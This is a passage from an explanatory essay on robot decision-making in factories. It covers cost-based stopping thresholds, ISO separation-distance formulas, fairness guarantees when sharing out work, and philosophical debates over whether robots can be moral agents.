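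Designers can make some of this checking easier. When people need to read the robot's steps or correct them live, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends splitting the controller into a higher level that names subtasks and a lower level that moves the arm. The log should record any corrections, because they make it harder to tell whether the robot or a person made the choice. Designers can also put a readable rule around the network. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit safety filter to π0.5 to keep the arm, and whatever it is holding, away from obstacles. In simulated tests, the collision avoidance rate rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. For collisions, an analyst can examine the filter much as she would examine machine B's limits, but the network still determines what the arm reaches for.

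### Does a robot only execute its program?

A sceptic may reject the whole exercise because the robot only does what its program dictates. *What makes AI 'intelligent' and 'caring'?* reports a common version of this objection, that a robot executing an algorithm without the capacity for choice and intention is not an agent on the standard account. Whether a robot could be a moral agent is a broader question that needs its own criteria. The issue here is only whether anything is left to decide once the program exists.

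Machine B's engineers decided how to treat every object inside *d*₂, but they couldn't know that someone would step over the line at 3:40 on a Tuesday, so the controller has to establish that this case falls under the rule. A first-aider who follows a written protocol also executes instructions, and we still say that she decided the patient wasn't breathing. The sceptic can answer that she might notice that the protocol doesn't fit and depart from it, which machine B can't do. That seems right, so we should attribute to the machine only the work of determining that the rule applies in this case, since the engineers set the policy.

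The policy is often the more important of the two. Suppose a narrow *d*₂ carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury each time someone approaches. That sounds acceptable for one approach, but over two million approaches across a fleet of robots, the engineers should expect about two injuries. Only the engineers decide about this total risk, because the controller handles one approach at a time.

Alaieri and Vellino would agree with the sceptic only about predictable robots. They argue that a robot whose actions are entirely predictable does what people programmed it to do, and that its manufacturers and users are responsible. If a robot learns its own principles from experience, as a child does, they think we should consider it responsible. They also argue that unpredictable robots are harder to trust, so they favour combining learned principles with fixed rules that guard against the worst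 failures.

Unpredictability seems a poor sign that a machine is deciding, though. A loose cable would make machine A unpredictable without giving it any more of a decision. π0.5 starts each movement from random noise, so it can move slightly differently in the same scene, but randomness isn't deciding either. Someone can also make decisions and be highly predictable, as a conscientious foreman is. Learned controllers can be rigid too, like the one in the robot that kept reaching for a missing bottle.

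Learning does weaken the sceptic's argument in another way. Machine C can meet situations that nobody considered, so the claim that the designers had already decided may be false. But the robot may not have decided either. If its data never represented the person, or the selection ignored them, then nobody made an ethical decision about that person, and the people who deployed the robot should explain why they didn't check.

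### Is "decides" the wrong word?

Another objection is that saying a robot "decides" is a metaphor taken too literally, because people deliberate, care about the outcome and sometimes regret it, and a controller comparing two numbers does none of this.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to defend such words. We can predict a system's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it would rationally do. He called the third method the intentional stance, and thought it legitimate wherever it predicts behaviour reliably. On his view, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs.

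The stance gives mixed results for robots. Saying that machine A "believed the man was a box" wrongly suggests that a bright vest would have helped, when anything that blocks the beam has the same effect. The design explains machine A completely and machine B almost completely. For machine C, "it took the carton for stock" may be the only short description that anyone can use. Even there, the stance can fail. If the robot in the salad dressing experiment had wanted the bottle, we would expect it to search or give up when the bottle was gone. So an analyst who writes "the robot thought" or "the robot wanted" should work out what that predicts and test it.

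In 2017, the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky set a stricter standard for researchers who describe their own machines. They accepted that computers make decisions, since computers choose between options, but held that a decision is ethical only if making it is part of how the agent develops ethical expertise. They concluded that it was misleading to suggest that a simulated robot was making ethical decisions when it tried to keep simulated people from falling into a hole.

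None of the three machines meets that standard. Machines A and B never change, and machine C's training only makes it better at picking goods. As a general definition, the standard seems too demanding. A foreman who has made the same careless choice for twenty years has learned nothing from it, but his choices are still ethical decisions. The standard works better as a limit on what researchers claim, because "ethical decision" suggests an understanding that the machine probably lacks. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* gives the example of a heart monitor on an intensive care ward, which is in an ethical situation even though nobody needs it to reflect on what to do.

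The analyst can avoid most of the trouble by writing longer sentences to state which data mattered and who chose the standard. For machine B, "The robot decided to protect the worker" is an overstatement. A more accurate description is "The controller selected a stop because the scanner measured less than *d*₂, a limit that the engineers set to prevent injuries."

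## Weighing the options with numbers

A robot's sensors often can't establish whether a person is present, so somebody has to decide how likely that must be before the robot stops. Stopping for a person looked easy in the earlier table of functions because the right action is obvious when someone is definitely there. People must also decide how far away the robot should stop, and how much output a company should give up to share work fairly. Simple arithmetic helps with all of these decisions, partly by revealing judgements that people made without noticing. The costs, probabilities and success rates in the worked cases below are illustrative and don't come from a real factory.

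### When to stop for a possible person

Suppose machine C's network gives a probability *p* that a person is in the robot's path, and the controller can either stop or carry on. Let *F* be the cost of a needless stop and *M* the cost that the designers set on missing a person. Stopping for a real person and driving through an empty aisle cost nothing. Then, on average:

- carrying on costs *pM*
- stopping costs (1 − *p*)*F*

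Stopping is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the rule is:

stop if *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

With *F* at 20 euros and *M* at 2 million, the threshold is 20/2,000,020, or about 1 in 100,000. The robot would stop even for a shape that was 99.99% likely to be a carton, because carrying on would cost 200 euros on average, ten times as much as stopping.

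The calculation also works backwards. A designer who picks a threshold *t* has in effect set *M* at *F*(1 − *t*)/*t*. If *F* is 20 euros, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 implies a cost of about 20,000 euros for missing a person. If the network outputs whichever of two labels scores higher, the threshold is one half, and missing a person is treated as costing the same as a needless stop, 20 euros. Designers don't have to justify that figure, which nobody would defend, because it never appears in the code.

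*M* is the cost assigned to missing a person, which is different from the cost assigned to a death. If one miss in 100 kills someone and the others do no harm, 20,000 euros per miss corresponds to 2 million euros per death. An analyst therefore needs to estimate the proportion of misses that are fatal before inferring from *M* what value was placed on a life.

It also matters whose losses *M* includes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The car had misclassified the situation and tried to pull over when it should have stayed still. The operator paid a settlement of several million dollars. A company could use such payments to estimate *M*, but they measure the company's loss, which may be far less than the pedestrian's.

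The rule is standard in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* analysed decisions in which different mistakes carry different penalties. The software library scikit-learn cites it in a credit example where labelling a good customer as bad costs 1 and the opposite mistake costs 5. The documentation gives a threshold of 1/5, but the exact formula gives 1/6. The shortcut *F*/*M* makes no practical difference when *M* is 100,000 times *F*, but it does when the two costs are close.

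A company might accept a small certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a ruinous claim, even if this raises its average cost. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) derives thresholds for companies worried about extreme liability losses. Such thresholds would probably make a robot more cautious, though to protect the company rather than the worker.

All of this works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about one in 1,000 of the scenes to which the network gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 contains a person. Suppose the network gives half-hidden shapes a probability of one in a million, although one in fifty of them is a person. Even with a threshold that looks very strict, the robot carries on, at an average cost of 40,000 euros each time.

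*A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) found a similar problem in power-grid security. Cost-based thresholds reduced risk with a calibrated classifier, but risk was high with an uncalibrated one, particularly when one kind of error was far more serious than the other. Robots that work near people are an extreme case, because failing to detect a person is far worse than a false alarm.

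Calibration is also hard to check at very low probabilities. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 low-scoring scenes contain a person, engineers would need to check about 300,000 independent low-scoring scenes and find no one. Consecutive video frames aren't independent because they show nearly the same thing. Even then, the result might not hold in a busier aisle. This is a good argument for stopping for anything that comes close, as machine B does, since a threshold of 1 in 100,000 gives little protection if nobody can trust the network's *p* to that precision.

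### Values in the threshold

Philosophers call the general point the argument from inductive risk. Its best-known version is in Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

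The usual objection is that scientists only need to report probabilities and can let others decide what to do about them. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which takes the same kind of judgement. Richard Jeffrey later defended the objection, and Isaac Levi argued that decisions about how to act presuppose these values but decisions about what to believe don't. Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner's supporters have answered Jeffrey and Levi.

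This dispute matters less for a robot, because its controller acts. If machine C had a separate thresholding step, Jeffrey could say that the network supplies the probability and the threshold contains the values. This division is attractive because a safety committee could debate the threshold without understanding the network.

Even when the network outputs a number, the engineers still have to make value judgments. They must accept that the network is calibrated, and how many test scenes they should demand first depends on what happens if they are wrong. Rudner's reply seems right about the engineers. It is less convincing about the network, which outputs a number without accepting any hypothesis about that number.

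### How far away to stop

Machine B doesn't estimate whether an object is a person, so its engineers have to choose a distance. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, gives a formula for the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the definition, which is the shortest distance permitted between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. The formula is:

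*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

The terms have the following meanings:

- *S*ₕ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes.
- *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake.
- *S*ₛ is how far the robot moves while braking.
- *C* is how far part of a body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
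- *Z*ᵣ is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes most of the specification's requirements. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers speed and separation monitoring in clause 5.14.5 and the separation distance in Annex L, which is normative and therefore part of the standard's requirements. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. It also doesn't cover hazards that arise from robots travelling on mobile platforms, so an engineer working on machine C's driving would need other guidance too.

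If the robot brakes at a constant rate *a*, the distance becomes a formula that engineers can calculate directly, as in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022). With *v*ₕ for the person's speed, *v* for the robot's, *T* for its reaction time and *A* for all the allowances together, it is:

*S*ₚ = *v*ₕ(*T* + *v*/*a*) + *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *A*

For example, suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the reaction time is 0.1 s, braking is at 2.5 m/s² and the allowances total 0.2 m. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s needs 0.4 s to brake, so the person covers 0.80 m in the 0.5 s before it stops. The arm moves 0.10 m before braking and 0.20 m while braking. With the allowances, the total is 1.30 m. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

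| Robot speed | Person moves | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 0.56 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.78 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 2.64 m |

For machine B, these figures suggest an outer limit *d*₁ of at least 1.30 m if full speed is 1.0 m/s, and an inner limit *d*₂ of at least 0.78 m if reduced speed is 0.5 m/s. Halving the speed reduces the circular keep-out area around the moving part from 5.3 to 1.9 square metres.

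The slower speed may or may not reduce output, depending on how people use the space. Suppose a worker stands one metre from the arm for half of each hour. An arm that can only move at 1.0 m/s has to stop while she is there, so it averages 0.5 m/s. An arm that always moves at 0.5 m/s never has to stop for her, so it gets the same amount done. Machine B gets more done than either, averaging 0.75 m/s, because it can move at 1.0 m/s while she is away and 0.5 m/s while she is there.

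*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a gradual version of this rule, in which the permitted speed rises steadily between the inner and outer limits. The system tracks where people stand, proposes new safety settings and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. This could free floor space lost to cautious guesses. But the tracking also produces a map of where workers spend their time, which raises the earlier questions about recording people.

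The largest term in the 1.0 m/s row is the person's own movement, so the result depends heavily on the person's assumed speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that another standard, ISO 13855, sets this speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. If the person moves at 2.0 m/s, the robot arm in the illustration would need 1.50 m. For someone running at 3 m/s it would need 2.00 m, so 1.30 m is too short for a person who runs towards the arm.

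Some researchers assume that people move more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small, and calculated a distance of about 0.35 m for a slow arm. At 1.6 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.53 m. The lower speed may be reasonable for someone leaning over a bench, but choosing it is another example of inductive risk, because someone could get hurt if the robot has to allow for faster movements.

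The braking figure can also be uncertain. A humanoid robot's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* presents its separation distance as a worst-case estimate, not a certified value.

Better information can ease the trade-off between speed and space. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) compared a standard method of separation monitoring with two controllers that also used the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap during braking. In 15,000 seconds of simulation with recorded human movements, the robot completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task with the standard method, about one every six minutes, and 994 with one of the new controllers, about one every 15 seconds.

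However, that controller could also swerve, while the standard one had to stay on its path, so we can't credit the whole difference to better prediction. Parma and colleagues warn that a swerving arm may hit fixed equipment or confuse the person beside it. Their other controller limits these detours and had a 63% smaller average path error.

Another way to save space is to treat objects differently from people. In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) propose smaller separation distances for driverless carts, because hitting one causes only financial loss. They used thermal cameras to detect people up to 4 m away. They also considered pressure-sensitive floors but found that weight alone wouldn't be enough to tell people from carts, since a heavily loaded worker can put as much weight on one foot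 as a light cart puts on one wheel.

The reasoning about money and injury seems right, but it raises the problem of the stopping threshold again. Clothing hides much of a person's body heat, so a worker in a hood and gloves could look more like a cart to the camera. Before shortening machine B's distances for carts, engineers would need to know how often the camera misses a person.

### How to share the work

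The last case involves fairness rather than injury. A robot hands out 100 parts to two workers. Worker 1 completes 90% correctly and worker 2 completes 70%. Giving every part to worker 1 yields 90 good parts. If the company guarantees worker 2 30 parts, worker 1 produces 63 good parts and worker 2 produces 21, for a total of 84. Each part moved to worker 2 reduces the total by 0.2 good parts on average, so the guarantee reduces it by six.

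This assumes that the success rates stay the same, but they may change. If worker 1 gets tired and completes only 84% correctly when she handles all 100, the guarantee does not reduce the total. If worker 2 improves to 80% with practice, the total under the guarantee rises to 87. A robot that never gives worker 2 any parts cannot find out whether worker 2 would improve.

Being given more parts to work on can also be either a benefit or a burden. Workers on piece rates earn more for doing more parts. On a fixed wage, the extra work may only make their backs sore, and then worker 1 has the stronger complaint about doing everything. The robot's designers have to know whether extra parts help or burden the workers before they can decide whom the minimum should protect.

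*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for a robot that doesn't know the workers' skills in advance. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler must balance trying machines with unknown payouts against playing the best one so far. A common solution is to choose the option with the highest sum of its average result and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as that option gets more tries. Without a fairness constraint, this method gradually stops choosing the weaker worker.

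Claure and colleagues prevent this by reserving turns. If two people are each guaranteed 25% of the turns, every block of four includes one reserved for each person. The algorithm gives the other two turns to whoever looks stronger at that point. The guarantee holds throughout the task, so the robot can't give someone no turns all morning and make up for it in the afternoon.

The study tested guarantees of 25%, 33% and 50% on 282 people recruited online, who played Tetris in pairs. The algorithm decided which partner controlled the next seven pieces, and each game lasted 30 turns. The weaker players trusted the system significantly more with a 33% guarantee than with 25%. Trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but that difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.061).

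The evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The paper gives *p* = 0.025 for the overall effect on trust, but its test statistic corresponds to a *p* of about 0.045. Fairness ratings didn't differ significantly between the three guarantees. Within the 25% group, though, the weaker players rated the fairness of their own share at 3.97 out of 7, compared with 4.82 among their stronger partners. Some participants thought better players deserved more turns, and one said this made sense but was also why it felt unfair.

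Team scores didn't differ significantly either, and the median score was higher with larger guarantees. Weaker players tended to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they stopped trying. The team scores are encouraging for anyone who wants to guarantee a share, but they don't show that guarantees don't reduce output. Each group had fewer than 50 teams, and a study of that size could easily miss a loss like the six parts in the illustration. A single game of Tetris with a stranger is also weak evidence about years beside the same colleague, when pay and injuries depend on how the work is divided.

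### Should anyone put a price on harm?

Many people will accept losing six parts for the sake of fairness but object to *M*. They may think that a worker's life has no price, and that an engineer who values it at 2 million euros has already done something wrong. The duty-based theories introduced earlier support this objection, since they can put a worker's right to safety above any gain in output.

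The standard reply is that any finite sensitivity to danger involves a trade-off. The threshold is zero only if *M* is infinite, and a robot with that threshold would stop whenever *p* was above zero, which for a camera-based system is practically always. A company that lets the robot move has therefore accepted some chance of missing a person. Suppose a stricter threshold would cause 500 more needless stops a day, at 20 euros each, and prevent one missed person every 20 days. A company that rejects the stricter threshold has declined to spend 200,000 euros to prevent one miss, even if nobody wrote that figure down. Rudner warned against making such value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and stating the price at least lets workers see and dispute it.

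I think the reply refutes the claim that nobody should trade any safety for output, but it doesn't show that a price should determine how much risk workers face.

Suppose a busy season raises the cost of a needless stop from 20 to 200 euros. With *M* unchanged, the threshold rises from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the robot carries on in situations where it would previously have stopped. Workers are then less safe because stopping the robot costs more. Someone who believes in a right against serious risk can object to this while accepting that the risk is never zero.

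Safety standards mostly avoid the problem by capping how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Under ISO 13849-1, performance level d means an average probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, and level b means below one in 100,000. Both limits stay the same however busy production is. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that part 1 of the 2025 robot standard requires level d for most robots, but only level b for those with an arm of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 mm/s.

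The caps still involve a trade-off between cost and danger. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year could have up to four dangerous failures a year at level d, although a failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at the time. Hartmann and colleagues note that the lower requirement allows cheaper safety systems for small robots. SICK, which sells safety sensors, explains in *More safety for humans and machines* that part 2 now sets the level for each safety function according to its risk, where the old edition often required level d for every function. Committees make this trade-off once for a whole class of machines, without a factory's weekly output to consider.

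These caps don't determine machine C's threshold, because engineers calculate the failure rate mainly from component faults. A network that runs as designed but gives a hidden worker a *p* of one in a million hasn't failed in that sense. Its designers would need a separate cap on how often the robot may miss a person, preferably for each worker as well as for the whole site, because the average risk can be low even when one person spends all day in the most dangerous aisle.

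A cap alone gives a company no reason to remove risks below the limit, even when doing so is cheap. The company could fix the cap first, then use prices, with a generous *M*, to keep adding precautions as long as they cost less than the harm they prevent. A rise in *F* might then lead the company to drop some of the extra precautions, but it could not push a worker's risk above the cap.

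## Judging whether the robot is a moral agent

Machine C may be incapable of acting rightly or wrongly, even though an analyst can show that it chooses to stop based on its own data and a committee can limit how often it may fail to detect a person. In this respect it may be like a sheepdog, which chooses its own movements. When the dog bites a lamb, we retrain it and complain to the farmer.

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, describes what he calls the standard conception of a moral agent. On this conception, moral agents can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, other people expect them to meet moral standards, and they are responsible for what they do. Normal adults meet all three conditions, while young children, animals and today's robots don't. Philosophers who want to count some robots as moral agents therefore have to loosen the conception, usually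 by dropping the responsibility condition. Their opponents try to explain what machines lack, and a few writers think the question is badly posed.

### Moor's four grades

Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) distinguishes four grades of ethical agent instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, such as a device that warns pilots when they are close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can also make such judgements, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality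 (mental states that are about something).

Machine A is only an ethical impact agent. Machine B is an implicit ethical agent, because its engineers set its limits to prevent injuries. Moor also allows for built-in vice. His example is a computer that a virus has configured to send spam. A factory equivalent would be a robot arm programmed to speed up whenever the supervisor leaves the room.

The line between implicit and explicit agents is harder to draw. The earlier robot that guarantees each worker a minimum share of the parts has fairness in its program as a number, but it doesn't consider fairness, just as machine B doesn't consider anyone's ribs. It would be closer to an explicit agent if it could notice that a worker due the guaranteed share now has an injured wrist, and work out whether fairness or health should take priority. But a programmer could also add a fixed rule for wrist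 injuries, then another for back injuries, and so on. In an earlier version of the article, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor says that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree, which seems right.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that the weaker "agents" aren't agents at all. For the lower grades, this is mostly a dispute about words, since an analyst could write "machine with ethical effects" and "machine with ethical safeguards" instead without losing any meaning. For explicit agents, the dispute is about more than words, because Moor claims that they could act *from* ethics and not merely according to it.

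He defends the claim by comparing ethics with chess. A chess program has no consciousness or free will, but it plays well because it receives the right information and processes it well, and he sees no reason why ethics should be different. One possible answer is that a good chess move is equally good whoever makes it and whatever their reason. Somebody who hands in a lost wallet only because he is on camera has chosen the correct option, but we may doubt that he acted well. The analogy works if ethics is entirely about choosing the correct option, which Moor's critics deny.

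Moor suggests judging the competence of explicit agents by comparing a robot's decisions with human ones or, better, by asking the robot to justify them. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, we would have evidence of its competence in that area. This test was demanding in 2009, but language models, the networks behind chatbots, can now write fluent justifications for almost any decision and for its opposite. Moor thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was probably that computers lack common sense. Language models have also weakened that objection, at least where people have written the common sense down.

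But a persuasive justification may have little to do with the choice. In the driving experiments described earlier, a model's planned path often improved while its written reasons stayed the same or got worse. Suppose machine C used a language model and reported that it had stopped because someone might be standing behind a pallet. An engineer could remove the pallet, change nothing else and see whether the robot still stopped. Good reasons alone would show only that the robot could write them, but if it also passed many such tests, it could fairly be called an explicit ethical agent in that warehouse.

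### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, lower the bar much further. They defend a "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. To be an agent, it needs:

- interactivity, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state
- autonomy, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus
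- adaptability, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes

It is a moral agent if it can also do things that cause moral good or evil.

Whether something has these properties depends on what they call the level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer takes into account. In 1961, the computer scientist Donald Michie described a machine that shows how much this choice matters. It learned to play noughts and crosses, and eventually stopped losing. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it could face, and each box held coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random and made that move. After a loss, he removed a bead for each move the machine had made. He doubled those beads after a draw and quadrupled them after a win.

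Someone who watches one game sees no adaptation, so at that level the machine isn't an agent. Over a tournament, an observer can see it change how it plays, so at that level it is an agent. But anyone who can look at the boxes and read the instructions sees a fixed procedure for moving beads, so at this level the machine fails the adaptability test again.

The main argument for counting machines as moral agents is a thought experiment set in a hospital. Two attendants monitor patients, make flexible decisions and revise their methods based on results. One kills a patient and the other cures one. One attendant is human and the other is a machine, but at the chosen level of abstraction we can't tell which is which. If we call the human a moral agent on that evidence, we must call the machine one too to be consistent.

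Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which here means being the source of a good or evil action, from responsibility, which makes praise and blame appropriate. They therefore don't conclude that we should blame the robot. We can already say that a toddler did something bad when he pushed his sister down the stairs, while blaming only whoever left the gate open.

Critics can object that the hospital argument works only because the chosen level leaves out everything that might distinguish the attendants. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to bring out differences between human moral agents and computers. Defenders can reply that some levels suit a purpose better than others, so an observer can't pick whichever gives the answer she wants. In a factory, however, this reply favours the critics. An analyst who can read the controller's code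 should do so, because otherwise a manufacturer could turn its robot into a moral agent by keeping the code secret. Once the analyst has read the code, the robot may no longer count as adaptable, as happens with the matchboxes.

Machine C's network doesn't change during a shift, so an observer who watches it for a day sees no adaptation. If the manufacturer retrains the network every month, a manager who watches for a year sees it adapt repeatedly. But the system that adapts is then the robot together with a team of engineers. Floridi and Sanders accept that organisations can be moral agents, and the company looks like a better candidate than the robot.

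They also model morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if some action violates it. Suppose the threshold is that an arm must never hit a person, and each approach carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a hit. The chance that *n* approaches all respect the threshold is:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

That is about 99.9% for 1,000 approaches but only about 14% for 2 million. The arm follows the same rule throughout, so whether it ends up good or evil depends mainly on luck and how long it has been in service. This makes the method a strange way to judge character, though it is a sensible way to decide when to call in an engineer.

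### Sullins and the guide dog

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, an argument he first published in 2006, Sullins builds on this approach but requires more. He considers a robot a moral agent if it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour appears intentional and it is in a position of responsibility. By autonomy he means only that nobody directly controls the robot. Its behaviour is intentional enough if we can't make sense of it without referring to a disposition to do good or harm. The robot is in a position of responsibility if we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a duty to somebody, as a robotic nurse might have towards a patient.

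He compares robots to guide dogs. People praise both the trainer and the dog, and nobody thinks of the dog as just another tool like a white cane. He thinks robots can similarly share moral agency with programmers, builders and users without being persons.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that robots can't be moral agents because they do only what their programs determine. His laboratory's robot, PERI, could either hold a globe or drop it, and dropping it represented a wrong act. PERI's program determined which it did, and adding a random element wouldn't have made the drop a free choice. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's choices too, so Bringsjord's argument would also rule out humans as moral agents. This reply works against anyone who demands a completely uncaused choice, but less well against someone who points out that people, unlike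 PERI, can examine what they learned as children and reject some of it.

Another weakness is that "we can't make sense of it otherwise" depends on the observer. A new worker may naturally say that machine C wants to get past her, but an engineer who can read its score for "person" has a better explanation. Responsibility may also be too easy to simulate, because a robot with a language model can assure a worker that her safety is its duty even if saying so has no effect on the arm. Sullins could answer that he asks about behaviour, not talk, and that his robotic nurse would have to understand its role in the health care system.

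He accepts that nobody yet sells such a nurse. He also says that modest present-day robots are moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction, which is hard to reconcile with his three requirements. His practical advice is clearer for complex robots that fall short of being our moral equals. He compares having one to owning a guard dog, and assigns most of the praise or blame to the owners and operators.

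### Intentions, consciousness and feeling

On the other side, Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from the traditional account, in which an agent has mental states, including an intention to act, that cause the agent to move. The movement then affects someone whom it can harm or help. A computer system can meet every condition except having mental states. Even if we described it as having some, she argues, it would still lack an intention to act that arises from freedom.

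Robots still differ from falling rocks, because people make and deploy computer systems on purpose, which gives the systems a kind of intentionality that natural objects lack. Brey discusses an example from earlier work by Johnson and Thomas Powers, who at that time did call some artefacts agents. A speed bump and a pothole can both slow a car down, but only the bump is there for that reason. Brey thinks it is false to say that the bump intended the car to slow down, because the intention belongs to the traffic planners. Likewise, the purpose of machine B's stop belongs to its engineers.

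Functionalists, who think that mental states are whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, will ask what is missing if some internal state of a robot does everything that an intention does. Johnson has to rely on freedom to answer them, and philosophers have never agreed on what freedom requires or whether people have it. Her argument therefore probably can't rule out every possible machine, but it doesn't need to for the three machines here, because a score and a threshold do hardly any of what human intentions do. Human intentions persist, fit into plans and make us look for another route when the first is blocked.

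In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Himma starts from accountability. Saying that something has moral duties means that we should evaluate its behaviour by moral standards and that it is accountable for meeting them. He argues that artificial agents would need consciousness for this, partly because praise, blame and punishment seem pointless if nobody experiences them. For example, a foreman can dread losing his job, but switching off machine B for a week deprives it of nothing.

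Some philosophers think the purpose of blame is to improve future behaviour. If they are right, consciousness may not matter, because engineers can improve a robot's behaviour by reprogramming it. But by the same reasoning, adjusting a loose brake would count as blaming the brake. Blame differs from repair because we normally expect the person we blame to understand why what she did was wrong. It is much less clear whether that understanding requires consciousness or only sufficiently good reasoning.

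The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that a moral agent must be sentient, or able to feel. She adapted an old thought experiment about zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. She considers algorithms rather like moral zombies. In her view, they can't be autonomous or accountable because they lack moral understanding, and nobody fully understands what it means to inflict pain without having felt any.

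We understand some harms that we haven't suffered. A supervisor can know why she should keep other people's hands out of the gripper without having had her own hand crushed. Moor suggests that a robot could similarly use a theory of human needs, and the behaviour that reveals them, to infer what people need without sharing their feelings. Véliz's defenders can say that the supervisor can extrapolate from smaller injuries, such as shutting a finger in a door, while the robot has nothing to extrapolate from. That seems a good reason to doubt that the robot understands pain, but it can still avoid causing pain, as machine B does with a distance scanner.

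### Right reasons and the wrong kind of history

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that something could still be wrong with an autonomous weapon that always chose correctly, because it would not be acting for the right reasons. They compared it to a soldier who enlists because he hates a particular race and wants to kill its members, but who only ever shoots legitimate targets. Most of us would object to sending him to war. They also doubted that anyone can write down moral judgement as a complete list of rules for a machine to follow.

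In a factory, the reasons for an action often matter less. A forklift driver who brakes for pedestrians only because he fears being sacked is not admirable, but the pedestrians are just as safe. As long as machine B stops, few workers would mind that it doesn't care about them.

Sharing out work is different. A robot might give a man lighter tasks the week after his operation only because the heavy parts ran out. He gets what he needs, but nobody has taken his recovery into account, and the next week he may be lifting castings again. Part of his complaint would be about reliability, which a better program could fix. Any remaining complaint would be that he wanted someone to give him lighter work for his sake. On Purves and colleagues' view, a robot can't do that, though a supervisor who set the allocation rule with him in mind perhaps could.

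Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, go further and argue that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would not be responsible, because of how it came to exist. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, in which an agent's history matters as well as its present abilities. If surgeons secretly replaced a woman's values overnight to make her an ideal employee, she might reason perfectly well the next morning, but we would hesitate to hold her responsible for acting on values that other people had installed. Robots are engineered, so they all have a history of this sort.

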